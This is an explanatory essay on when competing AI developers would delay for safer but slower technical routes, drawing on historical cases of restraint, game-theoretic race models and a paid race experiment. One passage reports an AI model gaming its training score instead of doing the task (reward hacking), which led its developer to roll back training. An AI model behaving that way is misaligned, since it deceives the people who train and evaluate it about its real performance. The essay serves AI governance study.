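# When Competing AI Developers Would Delay for a Safer but Slower Technical Route

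## The choice between a working technology and a safer one that is not ready

Developers sometimes have a technology that works but could do serious harm, while a safer version is slower, more expensive or unfinished. They can use the working version now or wait for the safer one. Waiting is harder when competitors also have the working version, because a developer that waits may lose customers or its technical lead to one that doesn't. Chemical makers, biologists and reactor builders all faced this problem in the twentieth century, and AI companies face it now.

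Explosives are a simple example. Liquid nitroglycerine broke rock far better than black powder, but a jolt could set it off. In 1867 Alfred Nobel invented dynamite by soaking nitroglycerine into an absorbent solid, which made it safer to handle. *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2023) counts dynamite as an early case of designing out a hazard. A firm selling the liquid in 1866 could have kept shipping it or stopped until someone found a stable form. Nobody could have told the firm how long that would take, and a mine with rock to clear that month would have bought from another seller.

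Liquid nitroglycerin was the *riskier route*, a technology or design that a developer can already use but that carries a higher risk of serious harm. Dynamite was the *safer route*, a different technology or design that serves the same purpose with less risk but is slower, more expensive or not yet ready. The *delay cost* is what an actor loses by waiting, which can include lost sales, a smaller lead over rivals or delayed benefits.

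In the model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), waiting also preserves the option to stop if the technology later looks too dangerous. An agent learns about the technology partly by developing it, which is risky because the step can't be undone, and partly by letting time pass, which the agent dislikes because it is impatient. A developer with no competitors could weigh the option to stop against the drawbacks of delay and pick a date. But if it has competitors, one of them may take the irreversible step while it waits, and it will have delayed without keeping the option.

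The harm from a delay can also fall on people who had no say in the decision to wait. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives a medical example in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Not all of those deaths can be blamed on the ban, since a vaccine might have failed or arrived late anyway.

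### A new design or added safeguards

A company that says it is waiting for safety may mean that it wants a different design, or only more protection around the one it has. Chemical engineers have settled terms for this distinction. Trevor Kletz, who did much to found the field of inherently safer design, described the approach as "the avoidance of hazards rather than their control by added-on protective equipment", as quoted in The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*. Chemical Processing's *Rethink your approach to process safety* gives examples. Replacing a flammable solvent with water removes the hazard. A dike around the solvent tank leaves the hazard in place and limits the damage. A switch that stops the pump before the tank overflows does the same, but it has to work when needed. Procedures and training, which depend on people, come last.

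Removing a hazard is more reliable than guarding against it, because safeguards can fail. Fire insulation may fall off, or a worker may remove it for an inspection and never put it back, as Nuclear Engineering International observes in an article on the same hierarchy. Companies still often start with the weakest measures, because writing an instruction costs less than adding equipment, and adding equipment costs less than rebuilding the plant. A safer design permanently reduces or removes particular hazards, but it can still be dangerous, as dynamite was. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) includes a warning against reading "inherently safer" as "inherently safe".

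For a developer facing competition, waiting to add safeguards is very different from waiting for a safer design. Adding safeguards usually has a rough end date, and the existing plant, code or trained model keeps its value. A new design may make them worthless and may never be ready. An AI company that postpones a model for three weeks to build better misuse filters is waiting for safeguards. One that passes up a more efficient kind of model because nobody could read its reasoning is choosing between designs, which gives rivals much more opportunity to get ahead. Firms' willingness to wait briefly for safeguards is therefore weak evidence that they would wait years for a replacement.

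### Who decides to wait, and what they hold back

*Unilateral delay* means waiting regardless of what rivals do. *Conditional delay* means waiting only if, or only for as long as, named rivals also wait. *Imposed delay* means waiting because a law or government order requires it. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance and law, sorts historical cases of restraint in much the same way, by whether an actor decides alone, several actors coordinate, or the restraint comes from outside. An imposed delay can still be one-sided, because a national law does not bind firms abroad.

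Whether a pause is unilateral or mutual matters most between states. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) explains that a government that restrains only its own AI industry is exposed to progress elsewhere, whereas in a mutual pause neither side falls behind an advancing rival. Its main example is a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Each side would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centers. These checks are a form of *verification*, which lets rivals or outsiders confirm that a promise to wait is kept. This supports a *credible commitment*, a promise that others can believe because they would see a breach and whoever broke it would suffer for it. Verification gets harder with time because compute keeps growing even when everyone obeys the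 pause, so a cheat who starts late needs less time to reach the frozen frontier than one who starts early. Whether the parties would want to cheat depends on the game they are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by rushing even if the other waits, while in a stag hunt, each prefers to wait if the other does.

In AI, developers also have to choose which activity to delay. A *frontier developer*, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of its time, can delay training a model or delay releasing one it has already trained. If it holds back a release, it loses revenue but keeps the model, can use it internally and can reverse the decision in a day. If it stops training, it also gives up progress. Rivals can notice a missing product more easily than a pause in training.

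Companies' promises treat halting development and halting deployment separately. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers on whether they would pause development if they could not control a model's risks, and none scored above 50%. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its highest risk threshold but did not address withdrawing models already in use. Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models but used weaker language about deployment. Since 2026 the industry has also used *pacing* to mean slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, a promise that is looser than either kind of halt and harder to check.

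Six questions separate one historical wait from another:

- Did the riskier route really work at the time?
- Was the safer route really safer?
- Who were the rivals?
- Who paid for the wait?
- Could anyone have seen a cheat?
- What ended the wait?

The first two questions help avoid giving a past case too much credit. Giving up a technology that did not work is no sacrifice, and a substitute may carry a hazard that nobody has measured yet. The standard example of cheating is the Soviet Union, which signed treaties against biological weapons and went on developing them. Jeffrey Heninger, who researched AI Impacts' historical cases, raises it in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* as a problem for his own optimism about bans. A wait succeeds if it ends because the safer route has arrived, but if it ends because a rival went ahead, the developer may have delayed for nothing.

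### What earlier comparisons found

The broadest survey is Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay. To test the belief that nobody can hold back a strategically valuable technology, he collected cases in which people did. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, and Japan's Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms for 250 years. Governments also deliberately abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they began or considered, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped their radiological "death dust" projects. Maas's longlist grew to about 160 candidates, though he says many still need much more analysis.

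Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than a theory of rational self-interest would predict. He is cautious about applying this to AI, because past unilateral restraint was helped by long development paths with no profitable product along the way, by a single institution's control of the technology, or by public aversion, and he finds these weaker or absent in AI. His cases are also of limited use for the present question because hardly any involve a developer with a safer substitute on the way; the sawmill investors, for example, were afraid of the law rather than of the saws themselves.

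AI Impacts used a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which an actor could expect to capture substantial value from a technology and passed it up because of harms that would fall on others. That excludes mere bad business, and it cuts the list down sharply. On its page *Incentivized technologies not pursued* the group counts only three cases as investigated, with these estimates of what the resistance cost:

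| Technology | Value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet deliberately) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, after local opposition grew into national movements |
| Vaccine challenge trials (infecting volunteers on purpose) | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards, which take blame for harm and get little credit for benefits |

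*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws several lessons from these cases. Social norms can be a strong deterrent, especially when enforceable regulation backs them. A few scientists can move a field at an early stage. After the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published on cooling aerosols in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. Blocking deployment also slows development, because developers learn by building. Nuclear plants got cheaper with experience until about 1970, when the trend reversed.

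Korzekwa also names the biggest weakness in the evidence, which is that the value at stake was mostly value to society. Earlier vaccines would have saved many lives, but it is not clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more by having them two months sooner. Companies may therefore have been far less tempted than the table suggests. Another weakness, beyond the one Korzekwa names, is that the resistance came largely from outside the would-be developers, from regulators, ethics boards, activists and scientific opinion. The cases are good examples of imposed delay but weak evidence about what a company does when it is free to proceed and a competitor is close behind. Chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant chemicals, would be closer to that situation, but AI Impacts lists them as a plausible case it has not investigated.

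*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), published by the American policy research institute RAND, compares nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Michael Vermeer chose these cases mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. He found that rules held where the people involved agreed on the risk and where there was something physical to monitor. He credits the success of the 1970s pause in gene-splicing research to a small community with shared norms and a narrow technical question. He thinks a moratorium on AI is unlikely to succeed without agreement about the risks, and notes that many signatories of the 2023 call for one promptly ignored it.

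His encryption case is the most useful for understanding delay by only one side. For about two decades, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. The policy probably slowed its spread, but motivated users still got it, including the buyers who most worried the government. There is also some evidence that American software firms lost market share to foreign competitors that faced no such restriction.

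### The selection problem

All of this work depends on which cases people notice. Maas points out that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but pay little attention to proposals that nobody built, so his own survey may undercount them. His later essay, *No True Scotland*, illustrates the problem with an example from the historian Benjamin Breen. In the second century, the Kushan empire built wooden towers taller than almost anything in Rome, but lightning burned them down entirely, and the record historians now have is limited to what did not burn.

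Records of restraint can be lost much faster than that. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed two delays. In February it had rolled back training of its Mythos Preview model after finding that the model was gaming its score instead of doing the task (reward hacking), and in April it had frozen some of its training environments. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced neither delay at the time. A rival in May had no reason to think that Anthropic had stopped anything.

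The opposite error is to count too many cases as restraint. If a company drops a technology because it would have lost money, that is not evidence of restraint, even if its press release mentions safety. Several entries on Maas's list are open to this doubt. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a culture that found petrol engines more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. Nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of both risk and cost, and it is hard to say which would have been enough alone. Maas worries about the reverse mistake, in which people look back at a decision made out of real concern and assume that the technology was never viable. The only way to avoid both mistakes is to find evidence from the time that the actor expected the riskier route to work and be profitable.

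Scholars have drawn opposite lessons even from a well-documented episode like the Baruch Plan, the failed 1946 US proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews how they have used it. Some take it as a warning that rivals will reject any scheme that locks in one nation's lead. Others point out that governments seriously considered it, and conclude that much more can become politically possible for a short time.

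Maas responds to thin evidence by including more cases, even premodern and obscure ones. This is a reasonable way to show that competitors can wait, since one solid case refutes the claim that they never do. It cannot show how often they wait, because nobody can count the occasions on which they might have. Heninger, who thinks a long pause on AI is feasible, grants that most technologies never meet a ban or stifling regulation, and that the historical evidence mostly concerns pauses of about 50 years. A collection containing only cases of restraint also cannot show why those developers waited. That requires comparing them with developers who had similar reasons to hold back but went ahead.

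## What game theory says about waiting while a rival may not

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists have applied it to patent races since the late 1970s, and AI researchers began adapting those models in the 2010s. Unlike in a patent race, a disaster in an AI race can hurt every competitor, including the careful ones. A small numerical example shows when waiting makes sense given this shared risk, and most of the published models can be read as changing one part of that example.

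### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to rush (take the riskier route) or wait (take the safer one). A developer that rushes has a 90% chance of beating one that waits. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. The chance of disaster is 20% if the winner rushed and 2% if the winner waited. A disaster destroys the prize, and each developer also loses an amount L, whoever caused it.

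Two waiters can each expect 0.5 × 0.98 × 100 = 49 from the prize, and two rushers 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40. If only one rushes, it can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72, and the waiter 0.1 × 0.98 × 100 = 9.8. The risk of disaster is then 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%, and both developers bear it. Subtracting the expected cost of disaster gives each developer's payoff:

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
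| Developer waits | 49 − 0.02L | 9.8 − 0.182L |
| Developer rushes | 72 − 0.182L | 40 − 0.2L |

Whatever the size of L, each developer would rather they both wait than both rush. But neither controls the other's choice, so each has to work out what to do if the other waits and what to do if the other rushes.

If the rival waits, rushing adds 23 to the expected prize and 16.2 percentage points to the risk of disaster. Rushing is then the better choice if 0.162L is less than 23, or L is below about 142. If the rival rushes, doing the same adds 30.2 to the expected prize and only 1.8 points to the risk, because the rival would probably have won and exposed everyone to the 20% risk anyway. Rushing is then the better choice if L is below about 1,678.

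Below 142 the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and both developers rush. Between 142 and 1,678 it is a stag hunt, in which both waiting and both rushing are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither developer gains by switching alone. Above 1,678, waiting is best even against a rival certain to rush.

In a stag hunt, the decision depends on how much a developer trusts its rival. At L = 200, waiting is better by 9.4 if the rival waits (45 against 35.6) and worse by 26.6 if the rival rushes (−26.6 against 0). The two balance when the chance that the rival waits is 26.6 / (26.6 + 9.4), or about 74%. The same calculation for other values of L gives:

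| L | Both wait | Rush against a waiter | Wait against a rusher | Both rush | Confidence needed to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | 53.8 | −8.4 | 20 | No level is enough |
| 200 | 45 | 35.6 | −26.6 | 0 | 74% |
| 500 | 39 | −19 | −81.2 | −60 | 27% |
| 2,000 | 9 | −292 | −354.2 | −360 | None |

The more a developer has to lose from a disaster, the less sure of its rival it needs to be in order to wait. A developer that is 60% sure its rival will wait should also wait at L = 500. At L = 200 it should rush, even though it would much prefer that both wait.

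The size of the speed advantage matters as much as the harm from a disaster. Suppose that rushing beats waiting only 60% of the time instead of 90%. Rushing against a rival who waits then yields an expected prize of 48, less than the 49 from waiting, and adds risk. Both waiting is therefore stable even at L = 0, where a disaster does no harm beyond the lost prize. Both rushing is also stable at L = 0, but only just (40 against 39.2), and once L passes about 11, waiting is best whatever the rival does. Two developers who care only about the prize might therefore both wait if the safer route is only slightly slower.

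### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first well-known model of an AI race, describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, set by chance between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins, so a team can raise its score by giving up safety. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

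A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0, a team does not mind who wins. In the worked example, e = 1 corresponds to L = 0, and e = 0.5 corresponds to L = 100, because losing is then halfway between disaster and winning.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity lower it. A larger µ raises it, because skill then matters more to the score and skimping on safety matters less. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take risks to catch up. If everyone knows everything, the leader needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up, so its safety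 level is its lead divided by e. Putting two teams and µ = 2 into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% |

More knowledge generally makes this race more dangerous. Teams that don't know anyone's skill, including their own, all choose the same safety level, and here skill matters enough for them to choose full safety. If each team knows only its own skill, a weak team has a reason to cut safety, but it wins only if its rivals are weak too. If skill is public, a leader with a close second has a reason to cut safety whether both are weak or strong, and such close contests happen more often. But when enmity and µ are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

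Developers in this model cannot wait and see, and they do not learn during the race whether a rival has cut corners. The harm from information therefore comes from knowing how capable rivals are. We can infer little from it about whether knowing that rivals are keeping a promise would help.

### Races with many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) lets developers react to each other. The race has many rounds, with a small benefit for the fastest player in each round and a large prize at the end. A SAFE player gives up some payoff in every round to be safe and moves at speed 1. An UNSAFE player keeps that payoff and moves at a higher speed, s, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its winnings. It may also be found out in any round and lose that round's payoff. Some players are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others start safe and then copy what their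 rival did in the previous round. The paper calculates which behavior spreads when players in a simulated population imitate those who do better.

In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything earned along the way. Players do better on average if everyone is safe than if everyone is unsafe, provided that the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s. But safe play spreads only if the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). This threshold is higher because an unsafe player can take the whole prize from a safe one. Per unit of time, two safe players get half the prize each. An unsafe player averages s × (survival chance) × ½ against another unsafe player and s × (survival chance) against a safe player, who gets nothing. Safe play spreads when a safe player's total from the two matchups, ½, is more than an unsafe player's total, s × (survival chance) × 1½, which rearranges to the second threshold.

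If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the players as a group gain from speed. Between the thresholds, at a 60% risk for example, everyone would do better with safe development, yet unsafe development takes over. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and argue that regulation helps there. Above 78%, players choose safety voluntarily.

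In long races, where the prize is far off and the earnings per round matter more, safe and conditional players instead drive out unsafe ones at the same 60% risk. Conditional players do especially well when outsiders rarely catch unsafe behavior, since they punish it themselves by copying it. The paper even favors encouraging risk-taking in some long races, because players are more careful than their own interests require.

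That advice depends on whose interests count. Welfare in this model is the players' average payoff, and in the basic version a setback hurts only the careless player. The results are similar when racers share the damage, but the calculation still leaves out people outside the race. In the range where speed is good for developers, it could still be very bad for everyone else.

### When a promise makes rivals slow down

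A binding promise to wait changes what a rival should do, if the rival believes it. In the worked example at L = 200, suppose one developer irreversibly commits to the safer route and the other can see this. The second developer would get 45 by waiting and 35.6 by rushing, so it waits. Both then get 45, instead of the 0 each would get if both rushed.

At L = 100 the same promise backfires. The rival would get 47 by delaying too and 53.8 by rushing, so it rushes. The developer that promised to delay then gets −8.4 instead of the 20 it would get from rushing too. So unilateral delay makes sense for a self-interested developer only if the rival would rather match it than exploit it. Otherwise the promise has to be conditional, and breaking it has to carry a heavy penalty.

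One way to do that is for each developer to post a bond that it loses if it rushes. At L = 100, a bond of 6.8 is enough to remove the incentive to rush while a rival waits, but keeping a developer waiting while its rival rushes would take a bond of 28.4. Making a promise of conditional delay credible therefore takes a bond about a quarter as large as a promise of unilateral delay would need. A bond works only if someone can detect the breach and collect the money, and a developer with enough political influence might expect to avoid paying.

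Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model this problem more fully in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm in their model divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but takes longer. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms leads the firms to put a larger share into speed and makes doom more likely once AGI arrives.

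The economists also found that a credible commitment can help everyone. If one company convincingly commits to more safety and a slower pace, competitors should slow down as well, according to an account of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work. Competitors gain because a disaster would hurt them too and because they face less pressure to keep up.

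Their model also has a critical market size, above which firms go on racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to Wioletta Dziuda, firms race because others are racing, and would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part. The same thing happens in the worked example at L = 500, where two rushing developers each expect −60. If one quit altogether, it would still face a 20% chance of losing 500 because of its rival, an expected −100. If it waited while its rival rushed, it would expect −81.2. Rushing is therefore the least bad choice for each developer, although each would expect 39 if both waited.

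This gives executives a reason to warn about AI while building it, and to ask for regulation that would bind them too. It does not show that any particular executive is sincere, because a company that expected rules to hurt its rivals more than itself would ask for the same thing.

Rivals may also slow down much less than the Chicago result suggests. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled three developers choosing how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan set the model's parameters so that racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on this research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximize the developers'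 joint payoff would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the risk to about 6%.

If only one developer adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last either, because each would gain by speeding up again. Gan measures the temptation by how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard (the accumulated danger of catastrophe) before a developer accepts it. With N developers the requirement is

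Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. In the baseline this comes to 8.3% a month, and 7.5 points of that come from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule the requirement is only r, or 0.25%, since someone wins the prize however slowly everyone goes.

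The 75% figure is an illustrative input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the outputs are not forecasts. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the racing requirement falls from 33 times the common rule's to about 7 times. Gan also found that rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves if the prize is large enough compared with what a developer keeps without winning it, and by speeding up if the prize is smaller. The baseline lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, so rivals there ignore a small slowdown and respond only to a big one. Whether a credible promise makes rivals slow down therefore depends on assumptions about the market.

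### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think an agreement to stop is hopeless often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any arms control around superintelligence would be unstable, because a country that broke the agreement could gain a permanent advantage within months. Hunter Ash argued that a country can build a nuclear bomb without firing it, but that people who fear AI doom themselves see building a superintelligence as the same act as using it. He concluded that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

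A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, challenges that arithmetic. In its model each side either builds superintelligence or does not. Winning is worth W if the winner controls its AI, losing is worth −W, and doom is worth D, a large negative number, to both. If nobody builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone can expect (1 − q)W + qD, where q is the chance of doom. Building alone is worse than a mutual pause once q is greater than

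W / (W + |D|),

and above that point the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 50% only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. The cost of losing to a rival does not appear in the formula at all. It affects what a side should do if the rival builds, but it gives no reason to break a pause that the rival is keeping.

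In the essay, a developer that holds back builds nothing. A developer with a safer route gives up less by waiting, which makes mutual restraint even easier. Without the safer route in the worked example, a developer rushing alone would expect a payoff of 80 − 0.2L, and a mutual pause would be stable only for L above 400. With the safer route, the threshold drops to 142, because two waiting developers still compete for the prize.

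Commenters on the essay objected to its values. A leader might value winning more than avoiding doom, either because the winner could shape the whole future or because superintelligence might save the leader from dying of old age. If W is high enough, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. The author also accepts that at a very low risk both sides might prefer racing together to pausing together, which is called deadlock. This can also happen in the worked example if delay makes the benefits less valuable. If the prize were worth only 70 by the time the safer route delivered it, both developers would prefer a mutual rush for any L below about 32, and they would have no shared interest in waiting.

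Another reply, made in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), is that a catastrophe shared by everyone cannot affect anyone's choice. The paper treats the race to AGI as a contest to move first, and argues that the shared loss cancels out when each side compares its options, leaving only the fear of coming second. This is nearly true in the right-hand column of the worked example, where the rival rushes. The risk there is 18.2% if a developer waits and 20% if it does not, so L hardly affects its choice. If the rival waits, the risk is 2% if the developer also waits and 18.2% if it does not, so L matters a great deal. The cancellation argument explains well why a race is hard to stop once it has started, but it does not show that two waiting developers would start one.

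A stag hunt also requires both sides to see it as one. If one developer believes L is 500 and the other believes it is 50, the second will rush whatever the first does. The first would wait if the second did too, but if it knows what the second believes, it should also rush. Convincing one side that the danger is serious therefore achieves little while the other remains unconvinced. This is a stronger objection than those about the value of winning, because one skeptical developer is enough to make both rush.

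*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the payoffs that supporters of racing assume and agrees that they form a prisoner's dilemma, but disputes that those payoffs are correct. It argues that racing brings less benefit than its supporters think and makes opponents more likely to race. The second point matters if the opponent is deciding whether it is safe to wait, but not in a true prisoner's dilemma, where the opponent would race anyway.

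Public statements by leaders of AI companies fit a stag hunt better. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men as evidence that the problem may be coordination. But such statements are easy to make, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to think it would wait.

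The same two economists later showed that each side of this argument can be right at a different level of danger. In the model that Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, set out, two firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. They summarize the danger of a race as a single effective hazard and compare it with two cutoffs:

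- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and firms cannot keep to the safe pace together.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping to the safe pace are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, keeping to the safe pace is stable and a permanent race is not.

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how much its rival's progress lowers them. These ranges match the three in the worked example. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, so it can move an industry out of a prisoner's dilemma without anyone making a commitment.

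In the middle range, a firm may lose very little by slowing down alone but still do better by racing. In one of their calculations, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leading firm faces a rival that always races. The leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it races from the start, a difference of about 1.5%.

### What changes the game

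**Repeated play.** A developer that cheats in one race may be punished in later ones. Suppose that the worked example at L = 100 is one of a series of races, and that after any cheating both developers rush in every later race. Cheating gains a developer 6.8 now but loses it 27 in each later race, so it is not worthwhile if the chance of another race is at least 20%. At L = 0, the chance has to be at least 72% to deter cheating. Fudenberg and Koh found that a threat like this can sustain a permanent safe pace whenever both firms prefer it to a permanent race, provided that the hazard is low enough that they would actually keep racing if the threat had to be carried out. The threat also fails if the first developer to arrive wins everything, as Aschenbrenner fears, because there is then no later race in which to punish cheating.

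**The number of rivals.** A developer that is 90% sure each of three rivals will wait is only 73% sure that all three will, if their decisions are independent. More rivals also increase the temptation to race. In Gan's baseline model, two racing developers spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three developers, those figures rise to 50% and 75%, and with four, to 95% and 81%. The baseline assumes that an extra developer adds no danger of its own at a given pace. When Gan let each one add danger, individual developers sometimes slowed down as the field grew, but the total risk still rose in every case calculated. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception to this pattern. More teams can mean less danger if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own strength, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

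A developer with a large lead can take more safety precautions than one with a close rival. In the Armstrong model with full information and enmity at 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 when it is 0.25 ahead of the runner-up, and complete safety when it is 0.5 ahead. In the September model by Fudenberg and Koh, a leader may pause until its rival catches up, after which both keep to the safe pace, but only if safety knowledge is not too far behind the technology. If that gap is large, waiting would sacrifice so much growth and expose the firm to disaster for so long that it prefers to keep its lead and race. A lead therefore makes a pause more feasible early on than after the technology has advanced far beyond anyone's ability to control it.

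**Side payments.** Developers have less reason to rush if the loser gets part of the prize, because the total stays the same but the gap between first and second place shrinks. At L = 0 in the worked example, an agreement that the winner hands over 37% of the prize is enough to make mutual waiting stable. At about 49%, waiting is best whatever the rival does. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the Armstrong model to study a related arrangement where firms promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Publishing research can have a similar effect. Gan calculates that if every developer released its capability findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, releases come late and leave things out, and foreign competitors can read them too. Prize-sharing agreements may also be hard to enforce, because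 the winner may have become too powerful for anyone to make it pay.

**Verification.** Suppose a developer can detect a rival's cheating in time to rush too. The arithmetic is then the same as for repeated play. At L = 100, a 20% chance of detection deters cheating, but at L = 0 the chance must be 72%. Imperfect inspection can work if a disaster would be harmful enough, but it has to be fast. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm advances until it stops for good, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is usually long, a firm that stops falls behind while the danger continues, and both may race until disaster occurs. If the delay is usually shorter, both firms eventually stop, although each would prefer the other to stop first.

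When trust is low, faster news that a rival has stopped can also do harm, so a modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than none. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. In one of their examples, a firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, but the danger is so high that two rational firms could still agree to stop at the same moment, as long as news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to arrive. With faster news, each firm loses so little by checking first that it would rather keep going until it sees the other stop, and the agreement fails. Stopping first and waiting for the rival to notice becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls to about 0.56 units.

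The longest delay in seeing a rival's AI progress may come before release, because a developer can train and use a model internally for months before rivals see it. When Fudenberg and Koh added such a lag to their September model, it made no difference at very low or very high levels of danger. At levels in between, firms could keep to a safe pace only if the lag was shorter than a certain length, because a firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead that its rival can't erase after discovering it. They suggest placing outside evaluators within companies to report on models before release. This does not contradict the warning by Armstrong and colleagues about too much information, because the teams in their model had made no promises that needed checking. But an evaluator who confirms that a developer is keeping to a safe pace will often also reveal how far ahead it is, and a rival that learns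 it is close behind has a new reason to rush.

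## How people and AI models behave in experimental races

In formal race models, players work out their best choice. Real people may instead copy each other or ignore a risk that ought to stop them. Researchers can test how people behave by paying volunteers to play a simplified race, but few have used a race in which the faster option is also more dangerous.

### A two-player race for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing one other company for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever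 had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Players also earned a small amount each round. They got 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 units each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the one who chose Unsafe got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

The cost of Unsafe play came at the end, when the winner (or both players in a tie) might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who chose Unsafe half the time under the 60% maximum therefore faced a 30% risk. For players who never change their choice, the rules give these expected earnings:

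| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
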